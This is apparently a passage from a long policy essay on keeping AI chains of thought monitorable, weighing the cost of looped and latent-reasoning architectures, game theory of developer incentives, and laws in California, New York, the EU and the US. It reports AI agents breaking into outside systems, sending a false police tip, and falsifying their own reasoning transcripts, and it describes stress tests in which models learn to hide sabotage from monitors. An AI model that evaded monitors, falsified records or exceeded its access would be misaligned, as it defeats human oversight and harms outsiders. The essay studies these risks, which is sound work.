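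Other findings conflict on whether looping saves any computing. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) finds that, with equal computing, looped models do worse than ordinary ones at predicting text and recalling facts but match or beat them on reasoning tests. The rule behind this result, reported in *SMELT*, is that running a block of layers *r* times is worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes are therefore worth about 1.38 blocks but use as much computing as two.

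Several later studies are more favourable to looping. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) found that models with two loops nearly match ordinary models trained with the same compute, despite having far fewer parameters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that looped models need less training compute than ordinary models to reach a given accuracy when developers train them for longer than is most efficient, as they often do to get a small model that is cheap to run. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter looped model that substantially outperforms ordinary models trained on the same budget.

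A model that saves resources in training may also need more computing for each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a looped model matched an ordinary model about twice its size on two reasoning benchmarks by using more computing per answer, but it still had a lower overall score. The loop mainly saved memory in that case.

The research is more consistent about how many loops work best. In *SMELT*, two loops did better than three or four on the same budget, because each extra pass forced the researchers to make the network narrower. Gao and colleagues also settled on two. Capping loops at two would therefore have cost a developer nothing in these experiments, while banning them might cost a tenth or a fifth of its training budget.

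Whether a ban would make models more readable than a cap is a separate question. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro, a family of small open models whose loop count a tester can change. In five of their eight tasks, they added the correct answer to the question as the user's guess, and in some runs they told the model to hide what had influenced it. They scored how well a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had relied on the guess.

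When the researchers raised the number of loops from four, Ouro's default, to eight, the smaller model's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed little change. The models' success rate also stayed about the same on most tasks, so the extra loops made some of the reasoning harder to monitor without making the models much more capable. (A model designed for eight loops might have made better use of them.)

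Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are systematically less monitorable than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. This comparison is noisier, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Still, the evidence so far favours limiting the number of loops over banning loops, since a ban would be more burdensome and it isn't clear that it would make models any more readable.

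### What latent reasoning saves

A looped model does more computation between tokens but still writes a chain of thought. Latent reasoning can replace some or all of that text, and its developers report larger savings, though the models are small.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) presents LOTUS, a method that roughly matched the accuracy of written reasoning on school mathematics problems in a three-billion-parameter model. LOTUS cut thinking time by a factor of 2.5 compared with reasoning written as equations, and by 6.9 compared with reasoning written in ordinary sentences. The difference suggests that readable reasoning is slow partly because it is wordy. Equations are still readable, so a developer could save some time by having its model reason in them, without making the model opaque.

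*LaTER* (2026) combines the two approaches. The model first explores a problem in its activations, then writes out its reasoning to check the work. Applied to an existing 14-billion-parameter model without further training, the method reduced the number of tokens by 16% to 32% on several benchmarks and mostly matched or improved accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the count fell from 15,730 tokens to 10,661 while accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.3%. With extra training, accuracy reached 80.0%, ten points above ordinary written reasoning, though that is a difference of only about three problems out of 30. If the result holds up in larger models, a developer that insisted on fully written reasoning would use more computing and get a less capable model.

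A new architecture does not always make a model harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma is a version of Google's Gemma that drafts a block of text and refines it over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma, even though it wrote less reasoning in every test. The paper also suggests that the model sometimes reasons in ways its text doesn't reveal. Even so, a rule against all unfamiliar architectures would make developers give up some efficiency for little or no gain in monitorability.

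### Models with readable internals

A much more ambitious approach is to build a network whose internal computation people can follow, so that monitoring no longer depends on what the model writes. This costs far more than keeping a chain of thought.

In an ordinary network, most neurons connect to many others, and it is hard to tell which connections matter for a given task. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an OpenAI team trained models in which nearly all the weights, which set the strength of these connections, are exactly zero. The team then removed parts of a model until they found the smallest set, called a circuit, that could still do a simple task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. To check that a circuit was the right one, the team replaced everything outside it with average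 values, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit instead, performance collapsed.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Setting more weights to zero makes a model less capable. A larger network can recover some of the loss, but it costs more. The team's announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, calls the models extremely expensive to train and deploy, and says it is unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain frontier models this way. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reported that the method still needs substantially more computing than ordinary training. It also remains difficult to keep the models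 interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *SMELT*'s largest model, which is also a research model, has roughly a thousand times as many parameters.

A law requiring readable internals today would in effect ban frontier models. The OpenAI team has had some early success with a less expensive use of the method, training a sparse model to translate the computation of an existing ordinary model. If that works at scale, a developer could keep its ordinary model and pay for an explanation of it.

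Some estimates for less thorough designs are more optimistic. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes dividing a model into modules with separate abilities, so that dangerous capabilities stay in known places. It estimates that similar approaches lose as much capability as a few percentage points of spending would buy, and notes that running only some of the modules for each token might reduce costs. The design might also need more parameters and specially labelled training data. A legislator should give these expectations less weight than measurements.

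### When a developer will pay

Whether a developer pays the tax voluntarily depends on what it gets in return. Let *t* be the tax, *b* the benefit that the developer itself gets from monitoring, and *e* the benefit to everyone else. A developer that considers only its own interests will pay if

*t* ≤ *b*

and society as a whole gains if

*t* ≤ *b* + *e*

A mandate improves the outcome only when *b* < *t* ≤ *b* + *e*, where *t* is the tax. If the tax is lower, the mandate changes nothing, because the developer would pay anyway. If it is higher, the mandate forces the developer to buy something that costs more than it is worth.

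Some of the benefit clearly goes to the developer. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the CoT caught substantially more than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. A company can use CoT monitoring to find out why its agents fail, fix faulty training tasks and avoid embarrassing accidents. But when a model attacks somebody else's systems, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July, much of the harm falls on outsiders. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught that activity if it had been running. A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable but doesn't monitor it could bear the whole tax and get very little benefit.

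Suppose that monitoring is worth $30 million a year to Larch and $100 million to everyone else. These numbers are made up, as are the three possible values of the tax:

| Tax | What Larch does without a mandate | Society's net gain if Larch pays | What a mandate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Pays | $110 million | Nothing |
| $80 million | Refuses | $50 million | A gain of $50 million |
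| $200 million | Refuses | −$70 million | A loss of $70 million |

A legislature wouldn't know which row applied. If it considered all three equally likely, a mandate would lose about $7 million on average, because the large loss in the last row outweighs the gain in the middle one. If the law exempted developers that could prove a cost above $130 million, the mandate would instead gain about $17 million on average. But the exemption would give developers a reason to exaggerate their costs, and they are the ones who know the true figures.

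The government could raise *b* instead of imposing a mandate. If Larch had to compensate outsiders for $60 million of the harm that monitoring would have prevented, its own benefit would rise to $90 million and it would choose to pay an $80 million tax. Compensation works less well for disasters too large for the company to pay for.

The hardest number to estimate is *e*, which depends on how likely models are to do serious harm, how much of that harm a monitor would catch, and whether something else would have caught it anyway. Two people who agree about the tax could still disagree about a mandate because they estimate these differently. And if Larch can satisfy the law with a model that only looks readable, the public gets little of the benefit even though Larch still bears much of the cost.

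### Two developers

Suppose Larch now has a competitor, Alder, and that keeping a model readable costs each company $20 million and is worth $30 million to it. Either company would pay if it were alone in the market. But if only one company drops readability, it can offer a cheaper or better model, and it takes $30 million of the other's business.

The table shows how much better or worse off each company is, in millions of dollars, than if both dropped readability. Larch's result comes first in each cell.

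| | Alder keeps readability | Alder drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch keeps readability** | 10, 10 | −20, 30 |
| **Larch drops it** | 30, −20 | 0, 0 |

Larch does better by dropping readability whatever Alder does. If Alder keeps its model readable, Larch gains $30 million by dropping readability and $10 million by keeping it. If Alder drops it, Larch gains nothing by dropping it too, but loses $20 million by keeping it. The same is true for Alder, so both companies drop readability and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if both had kept their models readable. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mandate on both companies would leave both of them richer, even before counting any benefit to the public.

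It also means that the tax on a company acting alone is a poor estimate of what a general rule would cost. If Larch keeps its model readable while Alder does not, Larch loses $20 million in direct costs and $30 million in sales. If both companies must do it, neither loses sales to the other, and the cost to each is only $20 million. Larch could truthfully tell a legislature that keeping its model readable alone would cost it $50 million, but the legislature would be wrong to use that figure as Larch's cost under a rule that also covered Alder.

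Reputation can change these incentives. Suppose bad publicity costs a company $25 million if it drops readability alone, but nothing if both companies drop it. Dropping readability alone now earns a company just $5 million, less than the $10 million it would earn if both kept their models readable. If each company trusts the other to keep its models readable, neither has a reason to do otherwise.

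But Larch has to trust Alder a lot. If Larch thinks there is a probability *p* that Alder will keep its model readable, Larch can expect 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) from keeping its own readable and 5*p* from dropping readability. Keeping it is better only if *p* is above 0.8. If Larch is only 70% sure of Alder, it might therefore drop readability even though it would rather not.

Davies and Bearman give two reasons for disclosure that fit this version of the game. Publishing monitorability scores makes a decline more embarrassing, which raises the penalty for dropping readability. It also assures each developer that its competitors are still accepting the tax, which raises *p*. But Astra's release suggests that the penalty may be too small to change what a developer does.

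There are signs of decline at other companies too. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than its earlier ones, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Developers may be giving up readability because of competition, but the decline doesn't prove that there is a race. It could also be due to better base models, which OpenAI says are the main cause.

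Looped architectures could make it harder for developers to trust each other. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* warns that a developer might train a model to use many loops, release it with only a few, and turn the number up as soon as it needed to compete. If Alder could do this in an afternoon, Larch would have less reason to rely on what Alder disclosed last month. At present, though, developers seem to have little commercial reason to turn the number up very far. Huginn, an early looped model, used an average of 32 loops in training, but Ouro uses four by default and Gao and colleagues' model uses two.

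### How the size of the tax affects the remedy

Delaney, Guest and Araujo wrote *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that everyone might benefit if developers kept their architectures monitorable, but that individual companies might abandon such architectures for fear of losing to competitors. They consider voluntary agreements, national policy and international agreements, and say that the choice among them depends on how the tax compares with the benefit to society.

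*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the report's authors, explains how this might work. If the tax is fairly low, companies could agree among themselves to accept it. If it is higher, a government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable CoT, or refuse to buy models that don't. If that drove research abroad or left domestic companies behind, governments would need an international agreement, which the post describes as difficult but not impossible.

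The game shows the reason for the last step. If Larch and Alder are in the same country, a national law stops them from taking each other's customers. If Alder is abroad, the law binds only Larch, which still loses $20 million in direct costs and $30 million in sales. A country with a large lead in AI might bear these losses for a while. In a close race, the law could leave more of the world's AI to developers it doesn't cover.

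Nobody knows which of these situations applies. In an informal survey reported in the post, people who work on technical AI safety estimated how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. The median answer was ten times, but answers varied enormously. The author guesses that coordination would probably fail if the gain were more than about three times.

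These guesses date from shortly after Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, before the experiments with looped models described above. A saving of 7% to 18% from two loops is far below the threefold limit, and developers could plausibly agree to give it up. LOTUS's 2.5-fold reduction in thinking time is closer to the limit, and its 6.9-fold reduction exceeds it. But those reductions were measured on easy problems, and the survey asked about overall efficiency in much more advanced systems. The experiments don't refute the guess of ten times, but they do show that developers may lose very different amounts of efficiency by giving up loops and by giving up fully latent reasoning, so a legislature should not assume that one rule will suit both.

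Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would make sense whatever the size of the tax. Developers would publish monitorability results in their system cards, governments would prepare to verify compliance, and outside researchers would look for ways to monitor new architectures in case the present ones disappear. The post adds that researchers should also try to reduce the tax. One idea is to paraphrase a model's reasoning during training before the model reads it back, so that the model cannot come to depend on strange private phrases.

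The post's author also worries that preserving readable reasoning could backfire. If developers kept to text for a few years under an agreement or a law that then collapsed, they would all rush to apply their accumulated computing power to architectures that had been off limits, and AI capabilities might jump suddenly and dangerously. Without the restriction, the change would have come more gradually. On the other hand, the extra years would give people time to study models they can still partly understand and to use those models for safety research.

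The author was undecided but leaned towards preserving readability. The danger of a sudden jump should be small if the forbidden architectures are only 10% or 20% more efficient, because there would be little to catch up on. If they are ten times more efficient, the jump could be enormous, and companies would also have the strongest reason to break the agreement.

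## The proposals and what current law requires

Larch and Alder would both gain from a rule that bound them equally, but the mildest current proposal is not binding. Others would require developers to disclose more, let outsiders check their claims, or stop using certain architectures and training methods. Existing law is much closer to the milder proposals.

### Industry norms

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers follow four norms: build tests of monitorability and publish the scores, prefer not to train CoTs to "look nice", prefer architectures that can't reason at length without a CoT, and use the scores to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architecture. If a legislature made these compulsory, the first would be a disclosure mandate, the second a process rule and the third a design rule. The fourth would be looser, since developers would only have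 to take the scores into account.

The norms give Larch a lot of discretion. The norms on training and architecture begin with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. The Forum's example of a good decision is an easy case, in which a developer rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its CoT much less legible. Larch's loop might offer a large saving for a small loss of legibility, and the norms don't settle that case.

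### Disclosing indicators

Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose more specific information. They say CoT monitoring depends on five conditions, in order. The model must reason in a CoT and need it for hard problems, the CoT must be readable, and it must reflect the model's real computation. A monitor that reads the CoT must be able to catch harmful behaviour, and must do better than one that sees only the model's actions. If an early condition fails, the later ones lose most of their value.

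Davies and Oliver Guest presented the original version at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. It proposed four indicators plus access to CoTs for outsiders. The November update counts access as a fifth indicator. It also adds details of the architecture, because a looped model could keep writing a CoT while depending on it less.

Davies and Guest chose the indicators by scoring 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: how informative the candidate was, whether a good way to measure it exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how willing developers would be to share it. The update also audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

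| Indicator | What it would show | Score out of 25 | Disclosure by each of the three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to raw CoTs and architecture details, for qualified outsiders | Whether the model still reasons in text, and needs to | 22 for CoTs, 17 for architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness, graded from 0 to 4 | Whether a person can follow the text | 18 | Partial |
| Faithfulness, on several kinds of test | Whether the text reflects the computation | 19 to 20 | Partial |
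| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor | 19 | Partial |
| Uplift | How much reading the CoT helps a monitor | 16 | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, because each has been reported by at least one developer. Their audit only modestly supports this. No developer scored above "partial" on four of the five, and a "partial" mark can mean that a developer tested one narrow area or released summaries instead of raw text. Developers also define legibility and faithfulness differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

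Access for outsiders has some precedent. Several developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and their raw CoTs for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access where an evaluation needs it. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share details of its architectures where they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it warns that these details could easily leak.

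The scoring also exposes a weakness in this kind of mandate. Training pressure on the CoT is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, and it got full marks for informativeness. But its total was only 12, because outsiders can't verify it and developers guard the details of their training, so it isn't among the five indicators. A regulator might therefore learn that Larch's monitorability had fallen without learning that Larch's penalty on embarrassing wording was responsible. (The scores are rough in any case, since one author assigned them and the other reviewed them, with no fixed definition of a 2, 3 or 4.)

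Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but mostly let them choose the tests. This makes it harder to train a model for one particular test and lets methods improve. But it makes models harder to compare, since Larch and Alder could choose tests on which their own models do well.

### Reporting on architectures before release

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared a week after Astra's release. It also proposes disclosure, but it would cover much more of a company's research. It applies to every general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes the company may never sell. One reason is that a company can abandon an unreadable architecture much more cheaply before it has built a product around it.

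Companies would first report the opaque serial depth of these models, which measures how many sequential steps a model can compute before it must write something readable. They could give the figure as a multiple of the depth of an openly available model. If that model had 100 layers and Larch's looped model had the equivalent of 180, Larch would report roughly 1.8. Outside evaluators would verify the figure but wouldn't necessarily need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims to the evaluators could be enough.

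Measuring depth alone would probably have missed most of Astra's gain in no-CoT capability. Pachocki put the depth of OpenAI's current models within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra's no-CoT time horizon was more than eight times its predecessor's. Redwood's other proposed measure, which could supplement or replace depth, would be more useful here. It compares how much a new method improves a model's no-CoT capability with how much it improves the model overall. A disproportionate rise in no-CoT capability would be a warning.

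Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability, ideally from stress tests. In one such test, a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Testers might begin by telling the model to avoid detection by a chain-of-thought monitor, then search for a better prompt, and finally train the model to conceal what it is doing. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report publicly, perhaps every six months.

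Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies them, what evidence would show that one is harmless, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Companies would also indicate how much of their research goes into such architectures. Larch could still write a permissive policy, but it would have to publish it before it had a finished model to defend.

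### Bans, and a test instead of a ban

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan go further in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, part of Google DeepMind. According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan want to preserve transparent architectures through developers' commitments or possibly regulation, and to scrutinise training practices more closely. A developer that moved away from the CoT would have to show that monitorability had not suffered. This amounts to a design rule with an exception for developers that pass a performance test. It also shifts the burden of proof to developers, so Larch would need evidence that its loop preserved monitorability before using it.

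A flat ban offers no such exception. Banning latent reasoning, nicknamed neuralese, would be a design rule, while banning training against the CoT would be a process rule. The forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, opened by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (username evhub), compares both with a rule about results.

Hubinger thinks latent reasoning and training against the chain of thought are dangerous almost entirely because they could help models hide sabotage. Defenders of these methods say monitoring will still work, perhaps because tools for reading activations will improve. Tests can settle this disagreement, so Hubinger would have developers agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. Testers would first try hard to elicit the model's ability to evade the monitor. The post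 suggests starting with a joint statement by developers or a transparency rule rather than a full ban.

This is a performance standard, and a company must meet it before using a model in its own work as well as before selling it. The monitor can use whatever methods the company uses in practice, including reading activations. If Larch failed the test, it could remove its loop, stop penalising the CoT or build a better monitor. The standard would also catch a model that had become harder to monitor only because its base model was better, which neither ban would do.

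One reply in the same discussion accepts the test but argues for adding a rule about architecture, for three reasons. The first is that the test comes at a bad time, after the model is finished. Larch's staff would have spent months on the model and would badly want to release it, so they would have strong incentives to argue that the testers had pushed it too hard or that an improved monitor was good enough. Starting again without the loop would be extremely expensive, so Larch would probably settle for a little extra training to patch the problem.

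The second reason is that tests cover only the misbehaviour that testers have thought of, while someone reading a CoT may notice something unexpected. The third is that the damage might appear too slowly. Suppose an ordinary architecture and a looped one both start with a no-CoT horizon of four minutes, which doubles every year for the ordinary one and every six months for the looped one. After three months the horizons would be about 4.8 and 5.7 minutes, and the developer could easily dismiss the difference as noise. After two years they would be 16 and 64 minutes, and by then the developer might have built everything around the looped architecture.

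Hubinger replied that it is easier to remove an architecture once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring than to forbid it beforehand. That seems right if the evidence appears early, but the case for an early rule on architecture is stronger if the evidence appears only after several generations of models. The two approaches can also be combined, as the person defending the architecture rule proposed.

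Another participant pointed out that an architecture that can reason indefinitely without writing anything has a precise mathematical definition, so a lawmaker could draft a ban on it. It is much harder to define when an ordinary model's CoT has drifted too far from readable language. A cap on opaque serial depth would therefore be a more practical law than a general ban on unreadable reasoning.

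In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter take the firmest position in principle, that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability. They open with the incidents of summer 2026, when agents from several companies got into outside systems. In one case, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. The paper's subtitle, "Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability", suggests why lawyers in particular should care. If Larch's agent had sent the false tip, a court might need to know whether it had misunderstood its instructions or set out to deceive, and a readable CoT could be the best evidence.

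Taken literally, the principle is stricter than the cost-benefit test in the previous section, because it would rule out a loss of scrutability even where the monitorability tax exceeded the total benefit to society. It also doesn't determine which kind of rule a legislature should choose, since disclosure, a ban on CoT penalties, a depth cap and a sabotage test could each serve it to some degree.

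### Limits on perplexity

Of the causes of declining readability, better base models remain the hardest to regulate. A recent proposal to limit how far AI exceeds human ability would address them indirectly. On November 30, 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted developers to agree on such limits, using perplexity as the yardstick, as Pachocki had suggested.

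Lower perplexity is associated with more reasoning outside the CoT, so a limit on how low perplexity could go might also slow the growth of no-CoT capability. In a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

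The last objection matters most for readability. Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, though a smaller model's control fell in OpenAI's earlier tests. A perplexity limit could therefore produce models that do less silent reasoning but are better at controlling what they write. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

### The case against a requirement

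Many of the critics want readable models but object to particular rules. Their most general worry is that a law would commit developers to today's methods too early. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This may require training the chain of thought, so a strict ban on such training could rule out process supervision even if research showed that it made models safer overall.

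A rule about architecture could also cover designs that do little harm to monitorability, such as DiffusionGemma. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues found signs that the model sometimes reasons out of chronological order, which a person reading from top to bottom might not expect. This did not make the model noticeably harder to monitor. Shah, who wants to preserve readable architectures, advised on that research. In an interview, Wiblin describes him as unenthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments of any kind under public or political pressure.

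A different objection is that text is the wrong thing to protect. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, supports CoT monitoring but argues that it is no substitute for reading what a model computes. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could query the main model, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, the study of how networks compute.

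The incident shows that written evidence can be unreliable, but not that activations would have been better. Henry acknowledges this by quoting Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum likewise judged that these methods could not yet replace CoT monitoring. It prefers architectures that need a CoT, but only until that changes, and a statute could include the same condition. Hubinger's test goes further by letting a company rely on activations as soon as they work well enough to catch sabotage.

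Some people who favour readability also worry about lost competitiveness. Delaney and colleagues worried that a national rule might cause domestic developers to lose business to foreign ones. This is a weak objection to publishing test results, which is a small burden, but a much stronger one to banning an architecture that turned out to be several times more efficient. It also applies less to a rule on raw CoTs if only qualified outsiders see them, because competitors then can't use them to train their own models.

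### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature calls SB 53 much narrower and describes its approach as very light-touch, relying on transparency to ensure safety. *California SB 53* (2025) states an intent "to create more transparency" but adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

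Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* lists the law's main duties. Certain developers must publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, and send information about catastrophic risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include some cases of a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring.

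SB 53 therefore addresses monitoring, but it doesn't require a readable CoT, a monitorability score or any particular architecture. Larch could add its loop and its wording penalty and still comply. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law doesn't require Larch to commit to not grading CoTs, but if Larch's framework included that commitment, a voluntary process rule would become enforceable in California.

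The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Larch would probably want to redact the details of its loop, so the public might learn only that something about the architecture had been withheld.

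The law's definition of a frontier model leaves a further gap. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a model qualifies only if the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan's figures count computing the same way as the statute does, SB 53's release-report requirement would not cover those models, and neither would a monitorability law that used the same threshold.

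Thresholds like this also don't cover changes made after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and a now revoked US executive order count the compute used in training but not the compute a model uses when it answers. If Larch released its model with two loops and later raised the number to eight, it could make the model harder to read without using more training compute.

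New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, is a disclosure law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. As her office described the law at the time, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law applies to monitorability only if a developer's protocols or an incident involves it.

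### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to requiring disclosure about readable reasoning. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

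Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The report must describe the architecture and training method at a high level and explain how they differ from those of the company's earlier models. It must also cover developments that change the overall risks from AI. The Code's examples include new architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and information that affects whether safeguards work, such as the CoT becoming less legible to people. Constantin observes that the Code therefore has signatories send the AI Office the reporting that Korbak and colleagues requested in 2025.

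If Larch had signed, it would have to tell the AI Office about its loop and about any loss of legibility that weakened its safeguards. It would not have to tell the public in the same detail, and the Code doesn't prescribe a monitorability test or a minimum score. The Code also expects signatories to give some independent evaluators access to their models' CoTs, where these exist, after release, but a model that reasons entirely in activations has no CoT to share.

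The Code goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by requiring signatories to decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept and to hold back a model that exceeds it. The Code mentions transparency into CoT reasoning as one possible safeguard but doesn't require it. Suppose Larch had justified its last release by arguing that a monitor would catch sabotage. If the new model evaded that monitor, Larch would need another argument or another safeguard before releasing it. This is a weak kind of performance standard, because Larch sets much of it.

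Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI and, according to its annual report, was a legal adviser to the AI Office on the Code.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled in Congress by late September 2026, as Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, mentions. On September 29 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

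Reuters reported the first deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These measures concern how companies manage risk, and none requires them to make their models readable or publish a monitorability score. The Accord could still affect monitorability if the standards require companies to monitor their agents and let auditors check that the monitoring works.

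Awkwardly, the companies must choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Cotra (2026) had already raised a broader version of this problem in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra values outside audits but argues that talk of verification is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could check. Monitorability is a good example, because the three companies in Davies and Bearman's audit measure legibility differently. An auditor who arrived at Larch in January could confirm that it had a monitor and a safety team, but would have no agreed score for judging whether the monitor could still read the model.

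## Whether developers would disclose without a mandate

An auditor would have more information if Larch had already published a monitorability score, but current law mostly doesn't require one. Economists have a well-known argument that firms will disclose without a mandate. Its logic is sound, but it depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for AI developers. According to the argument, firms with good products will reveal how good they are, and customers will assume the worst about any firm that says nothing, so eventually every firm reveals the truth, a result economists call unraveling.

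### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that might hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can say as little as it likes. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist selling to customers who buy only once, where one would most expect concealment.

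The same thing happens in a market with many developers. Suppose their models' monitorability scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each developer knows its own score, and customers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If nobody discloses, customers expect the average, so every developer gets 0.5. The developer with the best model could get 1 by publishing its score, so it publishes. That slightly lowers the average of the developers that are still silent, which gives the next-best one more reason to publish, and so on down the line. In larger steps, the process looks like this:

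| Step | Scores of silent developers | Price for a silent developer's model | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Everyone above 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Everyone above 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | Everyone above 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.0625 | Everyone above 0.0625 |

The process can't stop partway. Suppose every developer below some cutoff *T* stayed silent. Their average score would be *T*/2, so customers would pay that much for their models. But a developer just below the cutoff could get almost *T* by publishing its score, which is more than *T*/2 unless *T* is zero. So everyone discloses, except perhaps the very worst developer, which gets zero whether or not it publishes.

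Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of his many pieces of data to show. Milgrom calls this a persuasion game and notes that the two sides could also be a regulated firm and its regulator. In either case, the salesman or firm discloses everything relevant because the other side assumes that anything missing is very unfavorable.

Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require particular disclosures. If unraveling worked perfectly, a disclosure mandate would add nothing to a law against lying.

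For that to be true of monitorability, disclosure would have to cost nothing, and customers would have to care about monitorability and be able to check what developers say about it. They would also have to know that a developer has the information, and draw the right conclusion if it doesn't disclose it.

### Disclosure that costs something

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed what happens when disclosure has a cost, *c*. A developer at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general condition:

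*T* − *c* = average score of the silent developers

With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is *T*/2, so

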